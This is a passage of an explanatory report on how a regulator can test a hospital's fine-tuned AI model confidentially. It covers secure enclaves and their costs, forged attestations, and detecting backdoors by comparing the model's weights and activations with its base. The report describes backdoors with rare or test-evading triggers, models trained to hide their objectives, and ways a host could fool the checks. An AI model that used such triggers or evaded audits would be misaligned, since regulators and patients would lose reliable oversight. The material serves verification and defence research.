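Inference in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as on a GPU. The paper gives 21.7 times as the figure for its prototype, but that compares an ordinary processor with the GPU ($2.61 against $0.12). Most of the gap is due to the lack of a GPU, since the enclave slowed the processor by only about 10%. The enclave still cost 2.2 times as much as the ordinary processor, because part of the rented machine has to stay outside the enclave and the researchers needed a machine twice as large.

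The lower exam score also has little to do with the enclave, since the compressed model scored about as low outside it. The protocol can prove that the enclave made the compressed model from the original, and Schnabl and colleagues treat testing the compressed model as a valid approximation of testing the original. But the two differed by more than 7 points on exam questions, which shows a weakness in this approach. For a hospital model, the regulator would do better to test the exact weights that doctors will use.

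The protocol releases only a single number to protect patients, because a model's full answers might contain text memorised from their records. But this leaves the regulator with no saved answers to rescore. Paramkusham caught the curly-apostrophe error by rescoring saved answers, whereas an enclave would have signed and published the wrong percentage. The regulator could reduce this risk by keeping the answers inside a protected environment and regrading them there with a different program.

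### The 2024 pilot with two organisations

Schnabl and colleagues played every role in their experiment themselves. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a pilot in which Anthropic owned the model and the UK AI Safety Institute owned the test. OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for working with data that users cannot see, ran the pilot in 2024 on an H100 enclave in Microsoft's cloud.

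The test used no confidential material. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret questions. Each organisation also supplied a mock version of its material, in the right format but with invented content, so that a researcher could write and debug the test without seeing the actual material. Both organisations then reviewed and signed the code.

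Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the result took 71 seconds. People spent the other 27 minutes reading and approving code, and a test of realistic size, with lawyers involved, would take far longer. The participants asked for something like the padlock icon in a web browser, which shows users that a connection is secure without displaying the certificates.

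The pilot is good evidence that two organisations can follow the procedure, but weaker evidence that the procedure protects secrets, since there was nothing to steal. Bucknall and colleagues note that the pilot was also limited to a simple benchmark and that the evaluator had to learn the model's architecture. Revealing the architecture would hardly matter to the hospital group, because its model has the same published architecture as its base model.

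### The double-blind test of Gemini

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test in which both sides had secrets to protect. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) compare it to an exam that the student cannot see in advance. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models, whose weights are secret. The questions, which no model had ever processed, came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. They covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime.

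The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an independent non-profit, ran this evaluation. Its staff encrypted the questions, which then went into an enclave with a single H100 GPU in Google's cloud. Google streamed in the weights. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation, using its own private prompts to test for content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the answers.

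AVERI received the answers, not just a score, so it could regrade them if it found a mistake. A hospital group would have to think harder before allowing this, because its model might repeat a patient's history in an answer.

Trask, Messing and colleagues, most of whom work at Google or OpenMined, acknowledge that the test fell short of their own design. Google runs Gemini with proprietary code, and replacing that code with open-source components was too much work for the project, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all of the code or check it against an approved list. The source code of the enclave's operating system is public, and Google publishes the expected hashes, but outsiders can't reproduce the individual builds because each one takes a private signing key as an input. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

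These gaps all make AVERI more dependent on Google. Trask, Messing and colleagues argue for enclaves on the grounds that an attack would require the company running the computer to collude with the chipmaker. In this test, Google owned the model, ran the computer and vouched for the software. Google had little reason to cheat, and an outside evaluator's questions were still far better protected than if it had typed them into Google's public service. But a regulator facing a deceptive host could not accept the same arrangement. It would want another company to run the enclave and would verify the chipmaker's signature itself.

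The technical report supports the claim that the procedure works on a commercial model. It does not give the number of prompts or the model's scores, so readers cannot judge from it how safely Gemini behaves.

Secret questions also have a drawback. If the hospital model fails because a question names a drug that nobody sells in country A, the group cannot object because it cannot see the question. Bucknall and colleagues discuss the argument that developers who know an evaluator's methods can help improve them, and quote Anthropic staff who felt closer collaboration would have made one outside evaluation more effective. They still favour secrecy, and suggest that an accreditation body could vouch for the quality of evaluators whose tests nobody else sees. The regulator could also publish a few retired questions after each round.

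Enclave testing is still far from routine. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what anyone has put in place. Software is becoming easier to find. TikTok, for instance, offers ManaTEE, an open-source framework for testing models in enclaves.

In March 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, signed a research agreement with OpenMined. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) explains that the two will study how to test AI systems when the data, model or benchmark has to stay confidential, for reasons that include data protection and national security. The results are meant to inform voluntary standards, so the agreement doesn't give any regulator the right to demand an enclave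 test.

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, considers confidential computing, the underlying technology, a significant extra layer of defence but insufficient on its own to secure a whole system. Its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) notes the technology's vulnerabilities and lack of security certifications. All three trials used commercial clouds, and the risks are greater when a host runs the enclave on a machine in its own building.

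### What enclaves cost on large models

Schnabl and colleagues expected that an enclave with a GPU would cut their prototype's overhead to about fivefold. More recently, Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) reported that an enclave added just under 1% to the response time of a 32-billion-parameter model with long inputs, though the software was an unaudited research prototype.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the speed of the same models on the same machine with protection switched on and off. With protection on, a 229-billion-parameter model lost about 1.5% of its speed on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. With badly configured software, the loss was 30 to 40%. Training on eight GPUs slowed by 10 to 13%, because the GPUs exchange far more data during training and have to encrypt all of it. Asad and Grunseid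 work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in low figures. They also left out the time needed for attestation and starting the enclave, which matters more for a short test than for a service that runs all year.

The hospital group's 140-gigabyte model is too large for the single 80-gigabyte H100 in the Gemini test, but it would fit on one of the newer B200 GPUs that Asad and Grunseid used, which have about 183 gigabytes of usable memory. Testing the full model without compressing it is therefore feasible.

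White-box measurements add more overhead. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, ran them on GLM-5.1, an open-weight Chinese model with about 744 billion parameters, using eight H200 GPUs. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports an overhead of 33 to 38%. McCann-Sayles and Verma wrote it on behalf of Tinfoil, the company whose enclaves Pour Demain used. The paper's more detailed figures put GLM-5.1 at 33.4%, and the 38.3% seems to come from a different model. Without the white-box tool, the enclave slowed GLM-5.1 by only 6.7%.

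The difference comes mainly from how instructions reach the GPU, rather than from secrecy itself. To produce one token, the main processor sends the GPU hundreds of small instructions. Normally the software records the sequence once and then replays it with a single command. The white-box tool inserts its own code between the model's layers, and a replayed recording would skip that code, so the tool switches recording off. Every instruction then crosses the encrypted channel separately. On their own hardware, Asad and Grunseid found that protection increased the time needed to send one instruction from about 3.5 to 15.7 millionths of a second. In a simplified model with 181 instructions per step, protection made each step 2.4 times as slow without recording and only 4% slower with it.

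McCann-Sayles and Verma's timings suggest that the white-box tool, which lets an auditor look inside the model, slows a run more than the enclave does. In the set-up for which they give absolute figures, a run without protection took 0.445 seconds normally and 1.567 seconds with the tool. Switching on the enclave's protection raised the time with the tool to 2.168 seconds. An auditor who uses the tool in an enclave should therefore expect a run to take nearly five times as long as normal. That is manageable for a test of a few thousand questions, and the slowdown would shrink if the tool left recording on for the layers it does not read.

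The tool that Pour Demain used is also limited in what it can examine. According to *vLLM-Lens*, which introduces the tool, it works only with the residual stream, the running set of numbers that each layer of a model reads and adds to. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) had already argued in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that outside evaluators need access to model internals to find hidden risks. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface that would give evaluators measurements of those internals without the weights. The proposal limits how much data can leave the enclave, since someone might be able to reconstruct the model from enough measurements. Its abstract describes the enclaves as ready for production, while the interface still needs to be built and tested.

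### What 500 clean answers prove

Suppose the regulator runs 500 questions in an enclave and the hospital model answers all of them safely. The attestation proves that this happened, but the regulator needs statistics to infer how safely the model would answer other questions.

Let *p* be the share of questions in some large pool on which the model fails, and suppose the regulator draws *n* questions from the pool at random. The chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

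(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. With 500 questions, the failure rate is probably below 3/500, or 0.6%.

Whether 0.6% is good enough depends on how heavily the hospitals use the model. If doctors ask it 20,000 questions a day, a failure rate just under the limit would mean almost 120 failures a day. To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, the regulator would need 30,000 answers without a failure, or 15 million tokens at 500 tokens per question. The test would take 94 days and cost $870 in Schnabl and colleagues' enclave, or less than a day and $18 on their GPU. A 70-billion-parameter model would be slower and more expensive to run than their small one. Writing and grading 30,000 medical questions would cost far more than the computing.

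A failure rate based on only a few failures is imprecise. If 12 of 500 answers are toxic, the measured rate is 2.4%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.2% to 4.2%. Chance alone could easily produce the small differences in toxicity between Schnabl and colleagues' enclave, processor and GPU runs.

The 3/*n* rule also applies only to the pool of questions the regulator sampled from. A model with no failures on AILuminate's questions about weapons and violent crime could still often get a child's dose wrong. Even a pool of medical questions may differ from what doctors type, which includes abbreviations, spelling mistakes and pasted-in lab results. The regulator would get the most useful figure by sampling real questions from wards in country B, with the patients' details removed.

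This kind of test will almost always miss a backdoor with a rare trigger. Suppose the hospital model has a backdoor whose trigger phrase appears in one of every million notes. A random sample of 500 notes has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of including the phrase, so the model would almost always pass. An otherwise identical model without the backdoor would pass every time, so a pass gives the regulator almost no information about whether the backdoor is there.

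The 0.6% limit remains correct in such a case, because the model fails on far fewer than 0.6% of randomly drawn notes. But someone who knows the phrase can insert it deliberately. For example, a drug company's sales representative could persuade clinics to put the phrase into their letter template, which could trigger the backdoor in every letter.

The trigger can also be something common that is missing from the test. The group cannot see the regulator's questions, but it knows their format because it needs the format to connect its model to the test program. It could train the model to behave well unless a prompt contains a genuine ward code, which every real note has and no test question does. The regulator can make this harder by giving its questions the same headers, codes and layout as real notes.

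*AI Integrity* (2026), which covers backdoors and secret loyalties in AI systems, says black-box testing is insufficient for national security purposes and recommends combining white-box tests with audits of the training data.

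## When the party under audit owns the hardware

The enclaves in the 2024 pilot and the Gemini test ran in commercial clouds, where customers use enclaves to keep the operator's staff out of their data. Enclaves protect much less against someone who opens the server and attacks the chips, but a cloud operator has little reason to do that to a paying customer.

The hospital group, by contrast, would probably have to run the enclave in its own data centre, because its lawyers suspect that the tuned weights are not allowed to leave country A. The group would then own the machine and control the room it stands in, even though the regulator is checking the group's own claims.

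*C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) describes a commercial enclave system and is unusually explicit about this assumption. The system is designed to protect against the operator's software and administrators, but it relies on whoever installs the machine not to attack it physically. In a cloud, the same company usually fills both roles, so a customer who distrusts Amazon's or Microsoft's administrators must still trust the company not to do so. If the regulator accepted the same terms from the hospital group, it would be trusting the group not to tamper with the hardware, which is the one kind of cheating the enclave cannot prevent.

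### What the chipmakers promise

SecurityWeek reported that researchers with physical access to servers have obtained the secret keys that sign attestations. Anyone who holds such a key can forge an attestation. AMD responded in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations, because physical attacks are "out of scope" for SEV-SNP, its enclave technology. Intel took the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). In a related notice, Intel (2025) advised anyone relying on an enclave to find out how well the machine's owner physically protects it.

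Singh's *SEV-SNP*, a set of AMD slides from 2021, does list protection against "offline" physical attacks, which target a machine that is no longer running normally. This may keep a thief who steals a server from getting anything useful, but it doesn't protect a running server from its owner, who can work on it for months.

In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier argues that chipmakers can't set physical attacks aside, because physical access is "exactly the threat model" that enclaves should handle. The companies did publish the limits years earlier, and the limits do little harm to many buyers. For example, AMD's *Protecting the Public Sector with Confidential Computing* (2026) offers the technology to public agencies for use on their own premises, and an agency that wants to keep intruders out of its own data has no reason to attack its own server.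 But Schneier's objection is right for an auditor of that agency.

AMD's position on physical attacks may be changing. In December 2025 it released fixes for another flaw that takes physical access to exploit, although its security bulletin, *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, still places the flaw outside the threat model. AMD also lists "Physical & Side Channel Attack Mitigations" among the features of its EPYC 9006 processors, but doesn't explain which attacks these stop. The first servers with these chips were due in the last quarter of 2026, according to StorageReview's *AMD 6th Gen EPYC Venice* (2026). Until outside researchers have attacked the new chips, an auditor has no basis for relying on them to protect against the machine's owner.

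### Leaked questions and forged results

A physical attack can break an enclave's confidentiality, its integrity or both. Integrity here means what *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) calls computational integrity, the assurance that an output came from running the stated program on the stated input. In a technical paper, Intel (2026) describes its protection of confidentiality against physical attacks as partial. For integrity, it claims no protection against these attacks in one of its two operating modes and partial protection in the other.

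The hospital group already has the weights and the patient records, so the enclave only has to hide the regulator's test from it. If the group reads the questions while the test is running, that month's score is still correct, but the regulator can't rely on those questions to test later versions of the model. The regulator can limit the damage by using each question only once, but at 500 questions a month, it would have to write 6,000 a year.

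A failure of integrity is much worse, because the group could publish an invented score with a valid signature. Asking 30,000 questions instead of 500 would not help if the enclave never ran the test. The questions would probably leak as well, because a host that can forge the attestation can choose the key the regulator uses to encrypt them. A chipmaker can revoke a signing key once it learns the key was stolen, but a host that stole the key from its own chip will not report the theft.

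The group's ownership of the hardware matters less if the group is willing to cooperate. The regulator then gets nearly the same assurance from the group's machine as from a cloud server. The remaining worry is that other people have access to the server room, including the state's security services.

A careless group may forget to install security fixes, such as AMD's from December 2025, though it will not forge a signature by accident. The attestation covers the firmware, so the regulator can refuse results from machines with outdated firmware.

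A deceptive group that owns the hardware can spend as long as it likes attacking it, with no witnesses. The enclave still makes cheating harder, since the group needs specialists who can carry out the attack and keep quiet about it. But the regulator can't measure how much harder, and it should treat an attestation from the group's own building as little better than the group's signed statement. Because the regulator can't tell in advance whether a host is deceptive, a high-stakes approval needs some further protection.

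### Chips under another state's law

Even if nobody physically tampers with the machine, both sides depend on the companies that made its chips. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that an Nvidia GPU starts only with firmware that Nvidia has signed. Its confidential mode also requires a main processor from Intel or AMD, which are both American companies, as is Nvidia.

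A host outside the United States may fear that the American government could order a chipmaker to sign altered firmware, or that a chip already contains a backdoor. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, recall long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. A defence ministry could refuse the chips just because it can't rule out such tampering.

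This objection is weaker if the host already trains its model on Nvidia GPUs, because testing on the same hardware exposes little new. The host can also keep the test machine off every network. Petrie and Aarne (2025) note in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that Nvidia supports attestation checks on isolated networks, so the machine doesn't have to contact Nvidia during a test.

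The host might prefer a chip from its own country, but a government that controls the chipmaker could have it certify a signing key that is not in any chip. The host could then forge attestations without a physical attack.

A backdoor in a foreign chip mainly threatens the host's secrets, which the host can protect by isolating the machine. A false certificate from a domestic chipmaker threatens the auditor's result, and the auditor has no comparable precaution. This favours foreign chips for audits, but which chips are foreign depends on the host. If the hospital group were American, Nvidia would be its domestic supplier. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) points out that cryptographic proofs rest on mathematical assumptions instead of trust in a chipmaker. They therefore avoid the problem, although producing them takes a lot of computation.

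### A machine in a third country

The group and the regulator could rent an enclave from a cloud company in country C that neither of them controls. This restores the arrangement that enclaves were designed for. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a similar proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, in which the two sides agree on a neutral computer cluster and run their verification there.

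The regulator also has to confirm that the enclave is in C, because an ordinary attestation identifies a chip and its software but not the building. Intel's notice suggests that owners can use the certificates they hold for their machines to show which ones they control. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to tie an enclave to a particular provider's data centre. It still assumes that the provider does not tamper with the hardware, which is much easier to accept about a neutral company than about the hospital group.

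This remedy needs no new technology, and the main cost is renting the machine. The law is the bigger obstacle. Encrypted weights that contain memorised patient records may still count as personal data, so sending them to C could need the same approval as sending them to B. Classified weights could not be sent to C at all. The company's nationality matters too, because an American company may still have to obey American orders about its data centre in Switzerland.

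### Seals, cameras and inspectors

If the machine has to stay in country A, the regulator can try to make tampering visible. Technicians would put the server in a sealed case under a camera, and an inspector would examine the seals before and after each test. Much as in an on-premises audit, the inspector would have to be acceptable to both sides and allowed in under country A's law.

In arms control, the International Atomic Energy Agency already supplements its inspections with round-the-clock surveillance, as the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that seven included on-site inspectors and five included tamper-proof cameras.

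Those proposals mostly concern large data centres, where a cheat would have to tamper with many chips. Aarne and Petrie calculate that if inspectors test a random share *p* of all chips and *n* chips are compromised, the chance of testing at least one compromised chip is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 1/1,000 and *n* = 1,000, this is 63%. But a host that wants to forge a test result may need only one compromised chip, and with *n* = 1 the chance falls to 0.1%.

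The regulator, though, has the advantage of needing to guard only one machine, because the hospital group's model fits on a single large GPU. An inspector could pick the server at random from a supplier's stock, seal it and check every seal on every visit, none of which is practical for a cluster of 100,000 chips.

Seals protect integrity better than confidentiality. If the inspector finds a broken seal, the regulator can throw out every result since the last good inspection, but the group will still know any questions it saw. Repairs are another weak point, because a technician who opens the case to replace a failed part could also tamper with the chips.

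Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing seals, locks and cameras to AI hardware would take 2 to 10 person-years of work, with a usable design one to three years after the start. They warn that people have reportedly defeated some Cold War seals, and they recommend hiring outside specialists to attack any new design before anyone relies on it.

### The same test on rival chips

Suppose the regulator has the group run each test twice, once on an American chip and once on a domestic one, and accepts the score only if the results agree. Someone would then have to compromise both machines to fake a result, but could steal the questions by compromising either one.

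If each machine has an independent 10% chance of being compromised, the chance of a false result falls from 10% to 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, and the chance of a leak rises from 10% to 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. The regulator may well accept that trade, since it can replace leaked questions, but the group may not, because its weights are also exposed to a second chipmaker.

The calculation depends on the two machines failing independently. That is plausible for backdoors, because rival governments are unlikely to cooperate on one, but not for physical attacks by a group that owns both machines and keeps them in the same room. Pairing an Intel server with an AMD one helps even less, because both companies are subject to American law, both exclude physical attacks from their threat models, and both servers would probably contain Nvidia GPUs.

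Running a test twice roughly doubles the computing bill, and the results are hard to compare. Different GPUs round numbers slightly differently, so the same model can give different answers on each. The regulator would have to allow some disagreement, and a cheat could hide a small change within that allowance.

Aarne and Petrie suggest building the redundancy into a single device. Each of two rival blocs would supply a small security processor, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. These processors do simple, exactly repeatable work, so rounding would not be a problem. For illustration, Aarne and Petrie suppose that the second set of parts raises the security overhead from 5% to 10% of the cost of the AI chip. The blocs would still need an enclosure that they both trust, possibly two nested cases, one built by each bloc.

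### Hardware built for verification

Petrie and Aarne call such devices FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a design in which the AI chip sits in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, much simpler processor. This guarantee processor monitors the data and instructions entering and leaving the chip and signs claims about them. If someone tries to break in, the device erases its secret keys. If the enclosure reacted in time, the group could not read the regulator's questions or forge a signature.

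The published evidence does not show that a tamper-resistant enclosure can keep out a state attacker. Petrie and Aarne found four commercial devices with the highest American security rating for tamper protection, none of them publicly broken, but they think state attackers could probably defeat the best enclosures available. These devices also protect small security chips, while an enclosure for an AI chip has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat, and every opening for air or coolant is a possible way in.

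Development is behind early hopes. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) expected compelling prototypes by the end of 2025, given a concerted research effort. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne mentioned an existing prototype that measures power use. Such measurements can help identify the type of work a chip is doing but cannot confirm a test score. They put the cost of a full programme at $10 million to $100 million. If chipmakers built the features into their own designs, FlexHEG chips would take an estimated 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace other chips in frontier AI development.

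A regulator testing one hospital model needs only one trustworthy test machine. It doesn't have to replace the world's AI chips or control what they do in future. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes a description of such remote enforcement as "highly speculative" and "unproven". For audits, the enclosure is therefore the part of the programme most worth funding, and a tamper-evident version could come years before the full design.

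In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) try to avoid relying on a chip that both sides must trust. They would tap every wire that carries information into or out of a data centre and record a hash of everything that passes. An auditor could later pick a hash and require the host to send the matching data to a separate verification facility, which would check it without showing it to the auditor. A gateway device would remove any signals hidden in the timing of messages. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

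For the hospital model, such a facility could rerun some of the regulator's questions and compare the answers with the recorded hashes. The group would have to let the facility hold its weights, so the facility would probably need to be in country A. Someone would also have to enter the data centre to check that no wire bypasses the taps.

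## What comparing the fine-tuned model with its original reveals

A model whose backdoor has a rare trigger will almost always pass an enclave test, even if nobody tampers with the hardware. But the regulator in country B can also download the base model. Whatever the hospital group's training added must be in the difference between the two models, whether or not anyone types the trigger. Researchers call the study of this difference "model diffing".

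### Subtracting the weights

The simplest comparison subtracts each block of the base model's weights from the same block of the fine-tuned model: Δ*W* = *W*′ − *W*. If the group trained a LoRA adapter and then added it into the weights, an auditor who holds both files can still recover the adapter's product *BA* this way, apart from rounding.

The size of the difference is useful evidence of the fine-tuned model's origin. *ZipLLM* (2025), a paper on compressing stored models, compared Llama-3.1-8B with three models fine-tuned from it and with models from the Mistral-7B family. The fine-tuned models differed only slightly from Llama, while the Mistral models differed much more. If the hospital model differs only slightly from its declared base, it very probably descends from that base, though it could also have had some undeclared training.

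To find out what the model learned, auditors can use singular value decomposition, a standard technique, to split the difference Δ*W* into a sum σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …, with the largest σ first. Each term means that when the activity entering the block resembles the pattern *v*, the block now adds more of the pattern *u* to its output, with strength σ. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, showed that the top terms correspond to newly acquired behaviours. In commercial models, they could work out what the developers had concentrated on, including mathematics, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

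The same patterns can also be used to monitor the model once it is in use, by flagging any input that activates them unusually strongly. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) reports that in Zhong and Raghunathan's tests, this monitor stopped up to 100% of triggered requests and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of harmless ones. Nobody needs to know the trigger beforehand, but the host has to keep the monitor switched on.

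*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) turned the weight difference into a page of text. A script scored parts of the difference against every token in the vocabulary and listed the tokens that the fine-tuning affected most. A large language model, GPT-6 Astra, then read the page along with a short brief on the fine-tuning's purpose. The backdoor made a small coding model send web requests to the wrong address when a trigger phrase appeared. GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones, a false-alarm rate of 2.2%.

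The brief lets the reader separate unwanted changes from intended ones. When the brief listed the new address as intended, GPT-6 Astra flagged only 1 of the 47. A regulator could write a similar brief for the hospital model, which should have learned to summarise discharge letters but not to prefer a manufacturer.

The results are weaker for backdoors that the page was not designed to detect. GPT-6 Astra caught 11 of 16 models that used a look-alike address, and none of 12 that changed a single character. A short script that searched the page for unexpected words in web addresses did about as well as the language model. The coding model also had only 270 million weights, although a first check on a model with a billion weights found 9 of 9 backdoors and raised no false alarms on 27 clean models.

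### Reading an adapter directly

If the group keeps its adapter in a separate file, the auditor can examine that file without any subtraction. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) reduces each adapter to 20 numbers by computing five statistics for each of the four attention blocks in one layer, which move information between words. One of the statistics is the largest σ's share of the total. A simple rule such as "after *cf*, write HACKED" can fit into one strong term, while ordinary training tends to spread over several.

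For each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion weights, a simple classifier trained on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters correctly sorted all 100 new ones, 50 clean and 50 poisoned. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) also reports perfect separation of clean and poisoned adapters on a smaller model, using simple measures of the adapter's size.

These perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look. Finding no false alarms among 50 clean adapters means only that the false-alarm rate is probably below 6%, by the 3/*n* rule. The clean adapters were trained on general collections of instructions, school mathematics and trivia, so a hospital's adapter might look abnormal just because it is medical. The poisoned ones used two simple triggers, and nobody had tried to disguise them. Bulut's page of tokens, which is meant to reveal the content of a backdoor, caught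 none of 48 backdoored adapters. One of its two tables was empty because it covers a part of the model that those adapters don't change.

### Running both models on the same text

An auditor without access to the weights may still be able to ask the fine-tuned model and its original the same questions. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tested how much this can reveal. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 different sets of tools and had it rate the risk of 13 fine-tuned GPT models from 0 to 10. Eight of the models contained attacks from the research literature, such as backdoors and harmful answers in cipher, and five were harmless. Claude audited each model 20 times with each set of tools.

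| What the auditing agent could use | Attacks detected at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| A standard test of harmful requests | 19.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% |
| All tools, including the data | 56.2% |

The agent did best when it could find a cipher or a trigger in the training data and then try it on the model. The regulator in B lacks the data, so its results would be closer to the top row than the bottom one. The best detection rate, 56.2%, also depends on allowing a 1% false alarm rate, which is a single false alarm because there were only 100 audits of harmless models. With no false alarms allowed, the detection rate falls to 6.2%.

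A model's token probabilities are more informative than its finished answers. Even when its trigger is absent, a backdoor can make a word slightly but measurably more likely without changing what the model writes. Bulut ran the base and fine-tuned models on six ordinary coding tasks and listed the tokens that fine-tuning had made at least twice as likely. With this list, GPT-6 Astra flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 backdoored adapters, whereas examining the weights alone had failed.

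In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) made the same kind of comparison on general web text. They ran 1,000 passages through both models and, at each of the first 30 positions, subtracted the base model's score for every possible next token from the fine-tuned model's. They kept the 100 tokens with the largest increases at each position and counted which ones came up most often. The method needs only these scores, so a host could allow it without handing over the weights.

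### Subtracting internal activity

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 passages of ordinary text, unrelated to the fine-tuning, through both the fine-tuned model and its original. At the middle layer, each model represents each token as a long list of numbers, *h*. For each of the first five token positions *j*, the researchers computed δⱼ = *h*ⱼ(fine-tuned) − *h*ⱼ(base) and averaged it over all the passages. Averaging largely cancels the differences peculiar to one passage and leaves the shift that fine-tuning applies to almost any text.

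The next step is to translate the shift into words. One technique feeds it into the model's output layer, as though it were the model's final state, and reads off the most likely tokens. Another, called Patchscope, inserts the shift into a prompt that repeats words in pairs and records which word the model produces next. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were related to the subject of the fine-tuning.

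Minder and colleagues then exaggerated the shift by adding a multiple of it to the model's activity while the model answered everyday requests. They used the largest multiple that still gave coherent text. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, a model that had learned a preference for cats wrote about "cozy cat coffee".

Finally, an agent built on GPT-5 received the tokens and the exaggerated answers and had to say what the fine-tuning was for. It could also ask both models five questions. Across 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights, it identified the broad subject in 91% of cases. An agent that could ask 50 questions but saw none of the internal evidence did so in 39%. The first agent correctly described many of the details for 30% of the models, and the second for 1%. Because every fine-tuned model in the set had unusual training, the experiment could not measure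 how often the agent would report such training where there was none.

A more elaborate approach is to learn a shared dictionary of internal patterns for both models and look for entries that changed. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to isolate patterns that caused the new behaviour in ten test models, and did about as well as methods without a dictionary. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, warns that dictionaries can make an old pattern look new when fine-tuning has only rotated it. It recommends treating apparently new patterns as hypotheses to test.

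### Audits for hidden objectives

In a more demanding trial in 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit 52 supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and then trained it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of human auditors found the hidden objective.

Kocher and colleagues tried their token count on a public replica of that model, which has 70 billion weights and is the same size as the hospital group's model. A single pass brought up tokens related to at least a third of the 52 biases. The token "chocolate" ranked eighth, and one of the biases was that recipes score better if they include chocolate. Such matches are easier to see for someone who already has the list of biases. The token "math" counted as a match for a bias towards reassuring users that mathematics can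 be difficult, but few auditors would guess that bias from the word. The results also depended on the text used. Spanish and multilingual passages brought up colour words, which pointed to a bias about answers in Spanish. A regulator would therefore do well to use text that resembles real ward notes.

*AuditBench* consists of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's interests, and trained not to confess it. An auditing agent that could only chat with the models named the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. It succeeded in 58.0% of runs with the best tool, which used a second model to write many text fragments for the audited model to continue. Tools that read internal activity did worse than this one. Success also depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models. The average success rate across tools was 22.2% on the hardest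 group, which had been trained on example conversations and then with penalties for confessing.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made better use of the base model. They fine-tuned it hundreds of times, each time with a known behaviour, and then trained a single adapter that caused all these versions to describe what they had learned. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) had introduced a similar technique. With the adapter attached to the *AuditBench* models, the agent named the behaviour in 59% of runs, about as often as with the best tool in the *AuditBench* paper. The regulator could train such an adapter without the hospital group's help and send it to country A.

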